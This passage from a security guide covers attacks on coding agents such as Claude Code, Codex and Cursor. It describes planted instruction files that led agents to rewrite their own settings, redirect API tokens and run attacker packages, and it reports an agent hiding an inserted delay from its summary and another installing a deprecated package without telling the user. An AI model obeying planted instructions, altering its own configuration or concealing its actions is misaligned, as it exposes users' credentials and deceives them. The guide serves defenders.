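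The token in these tests was the one a client receives when its user signs in, whereas Check Point had captured an API key. Judging by the permissions listed in the token, a thief could run the model as the user, read the user's profile, upload files and open new Claude Code sessions, but could not create API keys. Anthropic issues a separate token for automated jobs, which permits less. When Backslash Security tried it on the part of the service that manages API keys, Anthropic's server refused it. A redirection therefore gives a thief less access when an automated job uses this token.

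Anthropic rated the report "Informative". It replied that an attacker who can change the address through the user's command-line environment already controls the machine. Backslash Security accepts this, but the argument doesn't apply to a committed settings file, because a contributor can get a change merged without controlling a colleague's laptop. Backslash Security proposes that the client show the destination and ask for consent before sending a credential to any address other than the default.

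Anthropic and Microsoft also cited the trust prompt when they rejected reports from the company Forever Security about the browsers built into their coding tools, according to Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026). Gal Weizman, who wrote up the research, replied that the prompt protects nobody in practice, because a coding agent is useless in an untrusted folder and so everyone accepts. This is slightly overstated, since a user who declines to trust an unfamiliar repository is now safe from the original Check Point attack. But when the prompt covers only the folder as a whole, the user can't accept the code and refuse the address in its settings.

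### A tool token captured after every rotation

An attacker can redirect traffic meant for tool servers in the same way. *Stealing MCP Tokens in Claude Code*, published in May 2026 by Mitiga, a company that investigates cloud attacks, describes a demonstration against Atlassian's tool server. Atlassian makes the ticket tracker Jira and the document store Confluence.

The attack starts when the victim installs a package from npm, the public library of JavaScript code. An npm package can run a script during installation, and this one's script edits .claude.json in the victim's home directory. That file holds the user's tool server entries and a list of folders the user trusts. The script adds the folders where developers usually keep their repositories to that list.

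Later, the victim clones a repository into one of those places and starts Claude Code. The trust prompt doesn't appear, because the file already records an answer, and Claude Code runs a hook from the repository. The hook replaces the address of Atlassian's tool server with the address of an attacker-controlled proxy on the victim's machine. The next time Claude Code opens or renews its session with Atlassian, it sends the access token through the proxy. The victim still gets search results and tickets.

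The hook runs each time Claude Code starts, so if the victim corrects the address, the hook changes it back at the next start. The standard response to a stolen credential is to rotate it, meaning to replace it with a new one. Here the victim has to remove the hook and the false address first, because otherwise Claude Code sends the new token through the proxy and the attacker gets that one too.

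Atlassian can't easily detect the theft either. The token is genuine, and the attacker presents it to the service that issued it, so it passes an audience check. Mitiga's researcher persuaded Claude Code, after some effort, to query Jira with the captured token. Atlassian's audit log then showed the real user's name and an Anthropic network address, as a company that uses Claude Code would expect. The token also covered everything the user had approved at sign-in, and Atlassian didn't ask for further consent before sensitive operations.

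### The dispute over scope

Mitiga reported the attack to Anthropic on 10 April 2026, and Anthropic ruled it out of scope two days later. According to Mitiga, Anthropic reasoned that the attacker must already have run code on the victim's machine and could therefore do many other things. Mitiga's timeline also mentions the user's initial consent, which SecurityWeek's *Claude Code OAuth Tokens Can Be Stolen Through Stealthy MCP Hijacking* gives as the main reason.

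The user's consent is the weaker of the two reasons. The user agreed to install a package, but the package's script, not the user, recorded the approval that kept the trust prompt from appearing. The argument about code already running is stronger because a program running under the user's account can generally edit any file the user can, and an ordinary client has trouble telling the program's changes from the user's. Mitiga concedes that the ruling is "defensible on those terms".

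OpenAI has reasoned similarly. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a malicious code library that wrote an instruction file for OpenAI's Codex. The file led the agent to insert a five-minute delay into a program and leave the change out of its summary. OpenAI concluded that the attack added little to the risk of using a compromised library.

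Mitiga replies that a typical malicious package steals what it can find during installation and then stops, whereas this one keeps collecting credentials for as long as the changed settings remain.

This is true of the attack, but it isn't unique to redirection, since other malware can also arrange to run again at each login. Mitiga reports that Claude Code kept its tool tokens in plain text in the same .claude.json file, so even without the proxy, the package could have read the first token there and the hook could have read each later one.

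Mitiga's point about where to find the evidence is stronger. The only visible anomaly is in a settings file that most security teams don't monitor. A team that deletes the package, rotates the token and closes the case would leave the attacker in place. Even if Anthropic is right that its client has no flaw here, defenders still need to monitor the file.

### Agents that change their own settings

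In October 2026, Forever Security reported an attack in which the agent itself rewrites the settings. The company had found a file named AGENTS.md in the Downloads folder on a customer's computer. Developers put such files in project folders to give coding agents standing instructions. This one was written to look like ordinary engineering guidelines, but it was meant to make an agent install a malicious npm package called function-color. The company's software blocked the installation.

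Nobody knew how the file had arrived in the Downloads folder. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) explains that a website can save a file there without a click or permission. Operating systems prompt the user for approval before running a downloaded program, but not before an agent reads a text file.

Weizman and his colleague Omer Samet then tested the file on Codex. Codex follows an AGENTS.md file only in a folder it trusts, and Downloads counts as trusted once the user has worked there. When the researchers opened Codex in that folder and gave it any task, it added a new tool server to its own settings and then installed the package. It did so in more than 90% of attempts. Most attempts used a harmless substitute for the package that opened the calculator. The researchers ran the real package once, in an isolated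 virtual machine.

The new entry went into Codex's main settings file, which applies to every project on the computer, so every later session ran the attacker's command. This part of the attack belongs with the flaws in which settings start commands, because Codex didn't send any credential to a changed address. However, a program started this way can still search for credentials.

The attack on Claude Code used redirection. Weizman and Samet wrote their own version of CLAUDE.md, a file that Claude Code looks for by name. The file asked the agent to save a small change to the project's settings, which it described as the company's internal gateway. The change set ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL to a server the researchers controlled. Claude Code normally asks a person to approve such a change, and it often refuses one that looks wrong, but it complied with this request in about 50% of tests.

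| Product | What the instruction file led the agent to do | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | Add a tool server to its settings and run the attacker's package | More than 90% |
| Claude Code | Send its API requests, with the sign-in token, to another address | About 50% |
| Claude Code | Run the attacker's commands within the same session | About 20% |

The two products received different files with different aims, so these rates don't show that Claude Code is twice as safe as Codex, though the researchers did find Claude much harder to fool. Wording mattered, as it did with poisoned tool definitions. Codex refused a short request to install a package, and the file for Codex runs to 13 kilobytes of dull guidelines.

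The researchers replayed a captured token against Anthropic's service, which accepted them as the victim. Help Net Security calls this taking over the account. Backslash Security read the permissions in the same kind of token and says that stealing one falls short of a takeover because the holder can't create API keys. Backslash didn't replay the token, so Forever's test is better evidence that a thief can use it. The two descriptions are compatible if "taking over" means acting as the user while the token lasts.

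Redirecting the client's requests to the attacker's server may do more harm than exposing the token, because that server can then answer in the model's place. The client treats the answers, including any tool calls, as the model's output, so the attacker can have it run commands with its sandbox (the barrier that limits what commands can touch) turned off. The redirect normally takes effect the next time the user starts Claude Code in the folder. In the same-session tests, the file also got Claude Code to start a helper agent, which immediately connected through the attacker's server.

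The conditions for the attack are fairly common, at least among Forever Security's customers. About half of them run a coding agent in the Downloads folder at least sometimes, and the company counted more than 1,300 launches of Claude Code there, according to Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier*. About a quarter of agent sessions open a browser, so an agent could itself visit the page that plants the file. These customers probably use agents more than most people, since the company monitors AI agents. The figures measure how often an attack would be possible, and the only planted file the company reports finding in real use was on that customer's computer.

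Weizman and Samet say that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows the instruction file in its folder is doing what its makers intended. But an agent can follow a project's instructions without permission to rewrite the client's settings. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists blocking an agent's writes to configuration files, wherever they are, as a mandatory control. This block would have stopped both versions of the attack at the first step, even if the model had complied every time.

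### How much access each attack needs

In Check Point's and Mitiga's attacks and in Forever Security's test of Claude Code, the client attached a valid credential to a well-formed request and sent the request to the address in its settings. The service that later received the stolen credential had no obvious reason to refuse it. The cases differed greatly in what the attacker needed beforehand.

| Attack | What the attacker needs first | Must the model comply? | What the attacker gets |
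|---|---|---|---|
| Check Point, before version 2.0.65 | A repository that the victim opens in Claude Code | No | An API key |
| Backslash Security, July 2026 | A change merged into a repository the victim already trusts, or an automated job that runs on the attacker's files | No | A sign-in token |
| Forever Security, Claude Code | An instruction file in the folder where the victim starts the agent | Yes, once | A sign-in token, then control of the agent |
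| Mitiga | A package that the victim installs, which runs code on the machine | No | Tool server tokens, including replacements |

Check Point's attack had the fewest requirements. The attacker had no account on the victim's systems and ran no code there, so Anthropic treated it as a flaw and fixed it. Forever Security's attack also starts from outside, with a web page, but it fails if the victim never runs an agent in the Downloads folder or if the model ignores the file. Once the model has written the new address, its later judgement doesn't matter, because the client reads the address automatically the next time it starts.

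The consent question that Backslash Security proposes would interrupt a redirection through a committed settings file and give a user one more chance to notice a false company gateway. Mitiga's attacker needs the most access, and no prompt in the client can reliably stop that attack. If the client stores the user's answer in a file the user can edit, a program running on the machine can write the answer in advance, as Mitiga's package did with the trust prompt.

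## Deciding which configuration to trust and noticing when it changes

A prompt can still protect the developer from people who can change her configuration but can't run a program on her laptop, such as a contributor to the shop's repository or the company behind her ticket tracker. For that to work, the client has to pin what she approved, which means recording the exact version, or a hash of it, and refusing anything that differs until someone approves it again. A hash is a short fingerprint of a text or file that changes if even one character does. Several popular clients have recorded only a server's name or a folder, which let an attacker change everything else.

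### Listing what supplies the configuration

A team can pin only the configuration it knows about. Claude Code reads the shared .mcp.json file and also the user's private server entries, which according to Anthropic can apply to one project or all projects. Plugins can include their own servers, which start automatically once the user enables the plugin, and a claude.ai account can supply more.

When two of these places define a server with the same name, Claude Code uses the whole entry from the higher-ranking one. A developer's private entry for a project outranks the shared .mcp.json file, so a colleague who checks only that file may see an address that the developer's client never uses.

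The configuration to track for changes includes server entries, and Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* adds hooks, instruction files, lists of pre-approved tools and settings that change environment variables, because each of these can start a program, loosen permissions, redirect traffic or change the agent's instructions. The tool servers should be tracked too, since they supply the tool definitions.

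Agents also add servers that nobody chose. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* describes research by Glow Labs on sessions in which coding agents installed or suggested abandoned tool servers. In 98% of those sessions, the package name apparently came from the model's training data, and in the rest the user had asked for the old package. Glow Labs studied only sessions where this happened, so the figures don't show how often agents make the mistake. The servers run through npx, a command that downloads and starts a package, so they don't appear in any dependency file, and finding them requires checking the client settings on each machine.

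### Reviewing changes before they run

For every item on the list, the team decides who may change it and who has to approve the change. In a repository, the team should review .mcp.json, the .claude folder and their equivalents in other clients as code, because some of their fields start programs. Mindgard warns that a reviewer can easily miss one changed word in such a file when a pull request touches forty files, so the reviewer should be someone who knows what the fields do.

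A client can act on a configuration change while someone is still reviewing it. In Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* (2026), Kev Breen describes a maintainer who trusted a project's folder months ago. The maintainer checks out a new pull request's branch and opens Claude Code to help review it. The branch contains a .mcp.json file with a server named after a familiar testing tool. In Breen's demonstration, Claude Code ran the server's command at startup, before the user had typed anything, and the command gave a remote attacker a shell on the machine. This worked even if the user hadn't signed in.

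Anthropic told Breen that Claude Code was working as designed, because trusting a folder also covers whatever the user later checks out into it, including other branches. But according to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code asks for approval in interactive sessions before it uses servers from .mcp.json, and Breen saw no such prompt. The repository's own settings may have approved the servers, though Breen doesn't mention such a setting. Adversa AI, a security company, found in May 2026 that a repository could approve its own servers once the user had trusted the folder. Until a team has tested its own version of Claude Code, it is safer to follow Breen's advice and read changes to these files before switching to the branch.

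Automated jobs have no user to ask whether a configuration should be trusted. Anthropic's Claude Code Action runs Claude Code on GitHub pull requests and issues. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-47751 Detail*, the action checked out the pull request's branch, read .mcp.json from it and approved every server in the file. An attacker could open a pull request with a malicious server entry. Once a privileged user or an automatic trigger started the action, the attacker's command could read the API keys and tokens available to the job.

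Tenable's *Anthropic Claude Code Action Runner Arbitrary Code Execution via Malicious MCP Server* (2026) gives the disclosure timeline. Tenable reported the flaw on 12 February 2026. The next day, a bot at HackerOne, which handles Anthropic's bug reports, classed it as a configuration issue. Tenable objected, and Anthropic reopened the report that same day. Anthropic confirmed on 24 March that it had released a fix, and the public advisory followed on 10 June, as OSV's *GHSA-8q5r-mmjf-575q* (2026) shows. NVD lists the fixed version as 1.0.74 and Tenable lists it as 1.0.78, so 1.0.78 is the safe choice.

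The fixed action restores .mcp.json and the .claude folder from the base branch, the branch the pull request would merge into. Claude Code then examines the proposed code under settings the team has already reviewed. A maintainer can do the same on a laptop by restoring those files before opening the agent.

Anthropic fixed this flaw but not Breen's, although both start with a malicious pull request. This is probably because the maintainer in Breen's case had trusted the folder, while nobody had approved anything in the automated job. Other automated uses are still at risk because Claude Code loads project servers without asking for approval in scripted mode. A job can avoid this by starting Claude Code with the `--strict-mcp-config` option, so that it loads only the servers the job specifies.

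### Approvals that attach to a name

Before version 1.3, Cursor asked the user to approve a project's tool server once and afterwards recognised the server by its name. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, showed how a colleague could exploit this. The colleague commits a server entry with a harmless command, waits for the victim to approve it, and then replaces the command while keeping the name. Cursor ran the new command without asking, and ran it again each time the victim opened the project. The Check Point researchers reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released a fix on 29 July. When they tested the fixed version, adding even a space made Cursor ask for approval again.

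GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, lists two severity scores for this flaw, 7.2 from GitHub and 8.8 from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD). The scores differ only because GitHub assumed that the attacker needs high privileges, while the NVD assumed low ones. The higher score better fits a team where every developer can commit to the repository.

Claude Code had the same weakness. Belt reports in *MCP Config Swap* that versions 2.1.34 and 2.1.63 stored only an approved server's name. The approval prompt showed the command and its arguments, but in later sessions Claude Code compared only the name. Anthropic closed the report for much the same reason it gave Breen.

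In February 2026, Mindgard reported similar behaviour in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, and all three companies closed the reports. In these clients the user trusted the folder, so if a command inside it changed, the new command ran at the next start. Gemini CLI listed the project's servers when the user first trusted the folder but didn't ask again after a change. Codex already calculated a fingerprint of the project's configuration, so OpenAI would only have needed to make it withdraw trust when the fingerprint changed.

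### What to pin

A pin should cover everything that can change what the model reads, what the client runs or where it sends data.

| Configuration | Content to hash | Example of a change the hash reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Tool definition | The name, the full description and the complete parameter list, with each parameter's name and description | New instructions to the model, or a parameter named after the conversation history |
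| Local server entry | The launch command, every argument, the environment variables and the exact package version | A different program under the same server name |
| Remote server entry | The full address, the connection type and the headers | Redirection |
| Settings, hooks and instruction files | The whole file and every script it refers to | A hook that looks the same but runs an altered script |

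Hashing only a tool's description is not enough, since Pearcy extracted whole conversations using only a parameter's name. Hashing only a hook's definition can also be insufficient. Datadog Security Labs found that Codex has the user review a hook's exact definition, but not the contents of the file the hook runs.

Environment variables and headers should refer to a secret instead of containing it. Otherwise every routine password change produces a new hash and another prompt.

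An entry that launches a package through npx without naming a version may fetch whatever version the public registry currently offers, so the code can change while the entry and its hash stay the same. Kan, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Injection*, recommend also hashing the tool's code and its dependencies.

Mindgard proposes that the client calculate the hashes when the user grants trust and recalculate them at the start of each session. If any hash has changed, the client pauses, shows the old and new text with the name of the person who committed the change, and asks again whether the user trusts the configuration. If the user declines, the client doesn't load the changed configuration.

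The client has to check tool definitions again whenever it fetches a new list during a session, because a check at startup would miss later changes. It also has to store the hashes where neither the repository nor the agent can alter them. Breen concedes that an attacker with access to the machine could still tamper with the hashes, much as Mitiga's malicious package tampered with the list of trusted folders.

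### What a hash misses

Invariant Labs calls it a "rug pull" when a tool's definition changes after approval, and compares this to public Python packages that become harmful in a later version. As of April 2026, the vendor PolicyLayer had found no publicly named victim of such a change, so the evidence comes from experiments.

Kan and colleagues got a harmless text-cleaning tool through a security review, then added malicious instructions to its description. They tested this attack in seven clients, all using the model GLM-5.3-Flash. Across three malicious goals, it succeeded 20.2% of the time on average, but the rate varied widely between clients. In Claude Code, the agent sent a test credential to the researchers' receiver in all 100 runs, while the same model in OpenCode never followed the added instructions in 300 runs. Comparing the definition's hash with the one recorded at review would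 have revealed the change in every client, whether or not the model followed the instructions.

The paper's main experiment, published in November 2026, changed the tool's code but not its definition. The updated tool still cleaned the user's text, but it also carried out the attacker's goal during the same call, such as sending out the credential file. The attack succeeded in every run in all seven clients, and 99.6% of the users' tasks still finished correctly. More importantly, all seven clients ran the new code under the permission the user had given the old code.

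The hash of the definition doesn't change in this attack. If the tool runs locally, a client can detect the update by hashing the tool's code, but it can't see the code of a remote server. The ticket tracker's company could start copying every search to a third party, and every hash on the developer's laptop would still match.

When a hash does reveal an update, someone still has to decide whether the update is safe, and waiting to install it delays its security fixes. Kan and colleagues tested several ways to automate the decision, including accepting a new file if it was similar enough to the approved one. A similarity threshold strict enough to block all three malicious updates also blocked 22 of 40 legitimate ones.

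Code review by a language model rejected 98.3% of the malicious updates when the code was readable, but only 6.7% after the researchers scrambled it with a tool called PyArmor. NVIDIA's scanner SkillSpector rejected all three scrambled malicious packages, but also all 20 scrambled legitimate ones. Rejecting all scrambled code may still be the right policy for a tool that handles credentials, because nobody can properly approve code they can't read.

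The researchers also ran the tools in an isolated environment and monitored what they did. This raised an alert in all 30 tests of malicious updates and in none of the 30 tests of the original tools. But one variant checked whether it was in the test environment and attacked only outside it. In a separate set of tests, each check took nearly two minutes on average, compared with 18 seconds for code review.

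### Prompts that describe a different action

Asking the user again helps only if the prompt describes what will happen. Adversa AI's *SymJack* (2026) describes a repository whose instruction file told the agent to copy what looked like a video into a documentation folder. The destination was a symbolic link, which redirects writes to another file, in this case the client's own settings. The user approved copying a video, but the copy added a new tool server to the settings. The next time the client started, it launched the server and ran the attacker's command.

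The attack worked on six clients, including Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and Cursor's command-line version. Google and OpenAI declined to treat it as a flaw because the user approves the copy. This reasoning is weak because the user approved something else.

Anthropic also rejected the report, but it changed Claude Code's warnings a few weeks later. Adversa AI writes that Claude Code now shows the link's real destination. In Adversa AI's own comparison of the two versions, however, the newer one warns about a sensitive file when the link leads to .mcp.json but still displays the path of the link.

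Pinning would catch this attack even if the prompt were no better. The settings would no longer match their pinned hash at the next start, and the client could refuse to launch the new server until the user had seen the entry itself.

### Who should judge a change

The companies that closed these reports don't dispute what the researchers saw, but they hold that a user who trusts a folder accepts its settings, including later versions. Anthropic expects teams to catch bad changes in code review. It told Breen that Microsoft's editor VS Code also doesn't ask again about trusting a folder after a checkout. But VS Code has a separate rule for tool servers and, as Mindgard points out, asks again when a server's configuration changes.

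Mindgard also argues that the folder prompt never mentions future changes. Under the vendors' interpretation, a developer who trusts a repository in January has also trusted a contractor who joins in July.

OX Security had a related dispute with Anthropic over the official software kits for the Model Context Protocol, according to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*. An application built with these kits can start a local tool server by running a command. OX's researchers found that the command ran even when no server started. If an application let its users supply the command, those users could run anything on the application's machines. The researchers report executing commands on six companies' live services.

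Anthropic replied that this was not a vulnerability, because it "requires explicit user permission for the file change". It later advised caution with local servers of this kind and left developers responsible for securing their code. OX argued that "developers are not security engineers" and that tens of thousands of them can't each be expected to discover and fix the problem.

Anthropic has a point about the kits, since their launch function exists to run commands and only the application has information about where a command came from. But by that reasoning the client is responsible for checking, and Claude Code is Anthropic's own client. Claude Code could compare a repository's server entry with the version the user approved, as Cursor has done since July 2025.

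It is less certain whether users could judge the difference. Breen notes that a malicious package launched through npx looks just like a legitimate one, so a careful developer might read the prompt and still approve it. OpenAI's reviewer raised the problem of approval fatigue, in which people who see too many prompts tend to accept them unread. Mindgard answers that a project's server settings often stay the same for months, so prompts about changes would be rare.

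That is probably true of settings files, but the same user also sees prompts for individual tool calls. In the Cursor forum post *Mcp(...) allowlist entries are written but never matched*, a user reports that the client ignored saved approvals and asked about every call to a server with around 30 tools. The only workable setting they found was "Run Everything". Someone who has clicked through dozens of routine prompts is unlikely to read the one about a changed command, so reducing routine prompts also makes pinning more effective.

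### Allowlists, signed definitions and registries

A managed allowlist gives the decision to people with the time and knowledge to make it. Administrators list the permitted servers in settings that users and repositories can't override, which Claude Code supports. However, someone has to examine every new server and every update while developers wait. The allowlist should also match a server's command or address, because matching only names repeats Cursor's mistake.

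Signed definitions require more work from the developers of tool servers. Kan and colleagues and PolicyLayer both describe a proposal called ETDI, in which the developer would sign each version of a tool's definition. The client could then confirm who published it and notice when the version changed. A signature protects against an outsider who alters the definition, but in a rug pull the attacker may be the developer who holds the signing key. Kan and colleagues point out that a signed update can contain malicious code and still pass every check of its origin. The client therefore still has to ask the user about new versions, so approval fatigue remains a problem.

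A registry of reviewed servers, such as Anthropic's directory, saves each team from examining the same servers again. But a review covers a server only as it was when reviewed, and a remote server can change the next day.

General package registries offer less protection. The npm registry can mark a package as deprecated, but npx still installs it. The deprecated tool servers that Glow Labs counted have had more than 17.3 million downloads since July 2025. In one session, an agent looked up a package, received the deprecation notice and installed the package anyway without telling the user.

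Help Net Security suggests that teams approve one server for each service, use the service owner's server where one exists, and check that a server isn't deprecated before approving it. For the online shop, that would mean one approved entry for the code host, with its exact address pinned. An agent would then need a person's permission to add another server for the same service, even if the model had high confidence in its choice of package.

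## Listing the credentials an agent can reach and narrowing what each permits

Pinning the code host's configuration entry controls where the developer's key is sent but doesn't limit what the key permits, and her key may give access to every repository the shop owns. If an attack gets past the configuration checks, the damage depends on which credentials the agent can reach and what each one permits. Few teams could list these without checking, so the first step is to take an inventory of the credentials and their permissions.

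### What the agent's process can read

The inventory should cover every credential the agent's process can read, including those nobody meant it to use. A coding agent on a laptop normally runs under the developer's account and can open nearly any file the developer can. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this ambient authority. Its examples of files within reach are .env and .aws/credentials, where Amazon's cloud tools store their keys.

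The obvious place to start is the client settings, followed by environment variables. A process inherits these variables from the shell that started it, so the agent may hold ones that the developer set for another program. The home directory holds SSH keys, cloud keys and the client's own sign-in token. Trend Micro's *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials* adds containers, logs, memory dumps and stored container images to the list. Chen and colleagues also found secrets in shell histories and temporary files. One skill wrote a private signing key to a temporary folder that any account on the machine could read.

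Old commits are easy to miss. Git keeps every earlier version of a file, and an ordinary copy of a repository includes that history. If someone committed a password two years ago and deleted it the next day, the agent can still read it.

Whoever compiles the inventory should work from the agent's own account and environment, and record each credential's name and location, but not its value. Asking the agent to compile it would be quicker, but would bring the secrets into the model's context.

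For each credential, the team records who owns it, what it permits, when it expires and which of the agent's tasks needs it. For the developer at the online shop, the result might look like this:

| Credential | Where the agent can read it | Owner | What it permits | Expiry | Task that needs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket tracker tokens | The client's credential store | The developer | Reading and editing all tickets | Access token after an hour; refresh token after long disuse | Finding and updating tickets |
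| Code-host key | The settings file | The developer | Reading and writing 40 repositories | In a year | Answering questions about one repository |
| Database password | The .env file | The shop | Reading and changing every table | None | Counting orders |
| Model provider's sign-in token | The client's credential store | The developer | Running the model, uploading files | The client renews it | Every session |
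| Cloud key | .aws/credentials | A contractor who has left | Managing servers and storage | None | None |
| Payment service key | A commit from two years ago | Unknown | Issuing refunds | None | None |

The credentials in the last two rows are the easiest to fix. The agent doesn't need them for any of its tasks, so the team can revoke them once it has checked that no other program needs them. The code-host key and the database password both permit far more than the work requires, and narrowing them takes more thought.

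### How common broad, long-lived credentials are

Three surveys give some idea of what other teams would find. Two come from companies that sell products for managing such credentials, and each of the three counts something different.

The most recent is from Hush Security, one of those vendors. According to Help Net Security's *Hardcoded MCP credentials found in public GitHub files*, Hush's researchers analysed about 82,000 settings files for major coding agents from public GitHub repositories. They sorted the fields meant for credentials by content, such as a reference to an environment variable, a placeholder or an actual secret. In the results, published in September 2026, 12% of the fields appeared to contain an actual secret.

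Of the credentials whose scope the researchers could classify, 53% gave access to a whole organisation, account, workspace or database. Of the credentials whose type had a known expiry policy, 80% didn't expire by default. Of all the hardcoded secrets, 24% were of a type that is both broad and non-expiring. These figures describe types of credential, so a particular key may have had tighter settings than its type suggests. The researchers didn't check whether any of the keys worked by trying to log in, and some may no longer work.

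Hush Security treats its figures as lower bounds because GitHub's search covers only default branches, leaves out forks and caps the results of each query. That is fair for the number of exposed secrets, but the 12% is a share, so the missing files could raise or lower it. The share could also differ in private repositories, where people are probably less careful.

Fifty-five percent of the hardcoded secrets had no format that identifies the company that issued them, so a scanner that searches for known key formats would miss them. The researchers also checked up to seven earlier revisions of each of 7,681 files with credentials. In 243 of these files, about 3%, someone had removed a secret from the current version but left it in an earlier one. Deleting the line doesn't help when the secret is still in the file's history, so the owner has to replace the credential at the service.

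An earlier survey by the vendor Astrix, *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), looked at tool servers instead of settings files. The company collected the README files of 5,205 GitHub repositories and analyzed them with a language model. About 88% of the servers required credentials. About 53% relied on static API keys or personal access tokens, and 8.5% used OAuth. Of the servers that took API keys, 79% got them from environment variables.

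These numbers are approximate. Skverer writes that the model probably misclassified whether some servers need credentials, and it failed to identify the credential type for 26.4% of the servers. READMEs also show what developers suggest, which may differ from what users do. Still, the gap between 53% and 8.5% is too wide for the model's errors alone to explain, and it suggests that in October 2025 a typical open-source server expected a static key.

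Chen and colleagues, who work mostly at universities, drew a random sample of 17,022 skills from the 170,226 on a marketplace called SkillsMP. They used keyword searches and code analysis to narrow the sample to 3,156 candidates. They ran each candidate in an isolated container with Claude Code and fake credentials, three times under ordinary prompts and three times with malicious text in the material the skill read. Three reviewers then examined the 1,427 skills that had behaved suspiciously and confirmed that 520, or 3.1% of the sample, leaked credentials.

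Most of these leaks were careless. The reviewers judged 437 skills merely vulnerable and 83 malicious. Leftover debugging output accounted for 73.5% of the issues in the vulnerable skills. A developer prints a token to check that the code works, forgets to remove the line and publishes the skill. This might do little harm in an ordinary program, but agent programs capture a skill's output and put it in the model's context.

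The definition of a leak is broad enough to include a token that reached only the model's context, even if no attacker received it. Credentials went to an attacker's server in 68 skills (0.4% of the sample), which is the better figure for outright theft. Both figures come from a single marketplace, and the code analysis covered only Python and JavaScript, one function at a time, so it will have missed some leaks.

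Of the 520 leaking skills, 107 had credentials written into their files. Many developers removed the credentials after the researchers contacted them, but the same credentials remained in more than 50 independent copies of the repositories. Only replacing a credential ends its exposure, as with credentials left in old commits.

### Giving the agent its own identity

In the developer's inventory, the agent uses her identity at the code host and the shop's identity at the database, so it can do whatever those identities permit. Microsoft (2026), which sells identity software, warns that an agent without its own managed identity and role limits may read or change data in ways nobody intended.

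If the agent has its own account, the team can set its permissions without reducing the developer's and revoke its access without locking the developer out. The service's log also shows whether the agent or the developer acted. In Mitiga's demonstration, by contrast, Atlassian's log recorded the thief's query as the real user's.

For the database, the shop would create an account that can read the orders table and nothing else. It could narrow this further with a view, a virtual table that shows only selected columns, such as each order's date and status. An instruction hidden in a tool definition could then still get the agent to query the database, but the agent couldn't read customers' addresses or change an order.

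A separate identity can also weaken security. If the shop runs one agent for the whole staff and gives it an account that can read everything any of them might need, a packer could ask the agent for salary data that her own account can't open, which is another example of the confused deputy problem. An agent with many users needs permissions that depend on who is asking, as well as a limit on what the agent may ever do.

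### Counting what a thief gains

Take the code-host key in the inventory, which can read and write 40 repositories. The developer's agent mostly answers questions about the storefront's code, so a key that reads that one repository would do. Counting each repository that a key can read or write as one permission gives a simple comparison:

| Key | Repositories it can read | Repositories it can change | Total permissions |
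|---|---|---|---|
| Reads and writes 40 repositories | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Reads 40 repositories | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Reads and writes one repository | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Reads one repository | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A thief with the broad key can copy all 40 repositories, including their histories, and search the old commits for more secrets. If four of the repositories each contain a working password, the thief now has five credentials, including the key. A thief with the narrow key gets a second credential only if the storefront's history contains one.

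Write access is worth more to a thief than the count suggests, because the broad key also lets them change the shared settings in any of the 40 repositories. Backslash Security found that Claude Code applies such changes in a trusted folder without a new prompt, so the thief could use each repository to reach the laptops of colleagues who work in it. Requiring review before a merge stops the thief from merging the changes directly, but they could still push a new branch. In Breen's demonstration, a maintainer only had to check out a malicious branch and start the agent for the attack to work.

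The narrowest key is read-only. To open a pull request, the agent has to write to the storefront repository, so it needs the key in the third row, which still leaves 39 repositories out of reach. The developer could use that key all the time for convenience, or keep the read-only key and switch when the agent needs to write.

### Asking for more when a task needs it

Switching by hand is tedious. A client that uses OAuth can instead start with a minimal scope and ask for more when a server refuses a request.

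Adding permissions step by step rarely leaves an agent with a larger set than planning ahead would. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, tested this using Google's tables of the scopes that each operation accepts. In 23,448 generated workflows, asking step by step produced the smallest set for the whole workflow between 98.8% and 99.5% of the time.

The larger risk is that the agent keeps access after the task that required it. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorising each call correctly from keeping permissions minimal over time. If the developer grants write access for one pull request on Monday and nobody withdraws it, the agent's writes on Friday will still pass the authorisation check. The client should therefore drop the extra permission when the task ends.

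The model also can't be relied on to use only the privileges a task requires. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios where a less privileged tool would have been enough. Six of the agents chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases.

Two OAuth standards help a team issue narrower tokens. The first, OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693), lets a program trade one token for another. The program sends the authorization server its current token and names the scope and audience it wants. It can attach a second token that identifies the agent. The server checks the request, applies its own rules and returns a new token, which can name both the developer and the agent acting for her.

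Suppose a company gateway holds a token that can read and edit all the developer's tickets. Before a search, the gateway could exchange it for a token that can only read them, and make the call with that one. A thief who captured the new token couldn't use it to edit tickets. The standard doesn't guarantee that the new token will be narrower, since that depends on the authorization server's rules. The exchange also helps little if the agent can read the original token, so the gateway has to keep that token out of the agent's reach.

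The second standard, Rich Authorization Requests or RFC 9396, deals with the limits of scopes as a language. A scope is a short label whose meaning the service fixes in advance. A service might have a label for reading repositories, but it can hardly have one for every repository or every payment amount. With RFC 9396, the client sends a structured description instead. For the storefront it might look like this, with an invented type name:

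```json
[{
  "type": "repository_access",
  "actions": ["read"],
  "identifier": "shop/storefront"
}]
```

The authorization server can show these details to the user and attach them to the token it issues. The code host must then check them on every request. A payment service could define its own type with fields for the amount and the recipient. But the service has to define and enforce the type, and an authorization server must refuse a type it doesn't recognise, so a client can't use the standard to narrow access at a service that supports only a few broad scopes.

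### Calculating the smallest set of scopes

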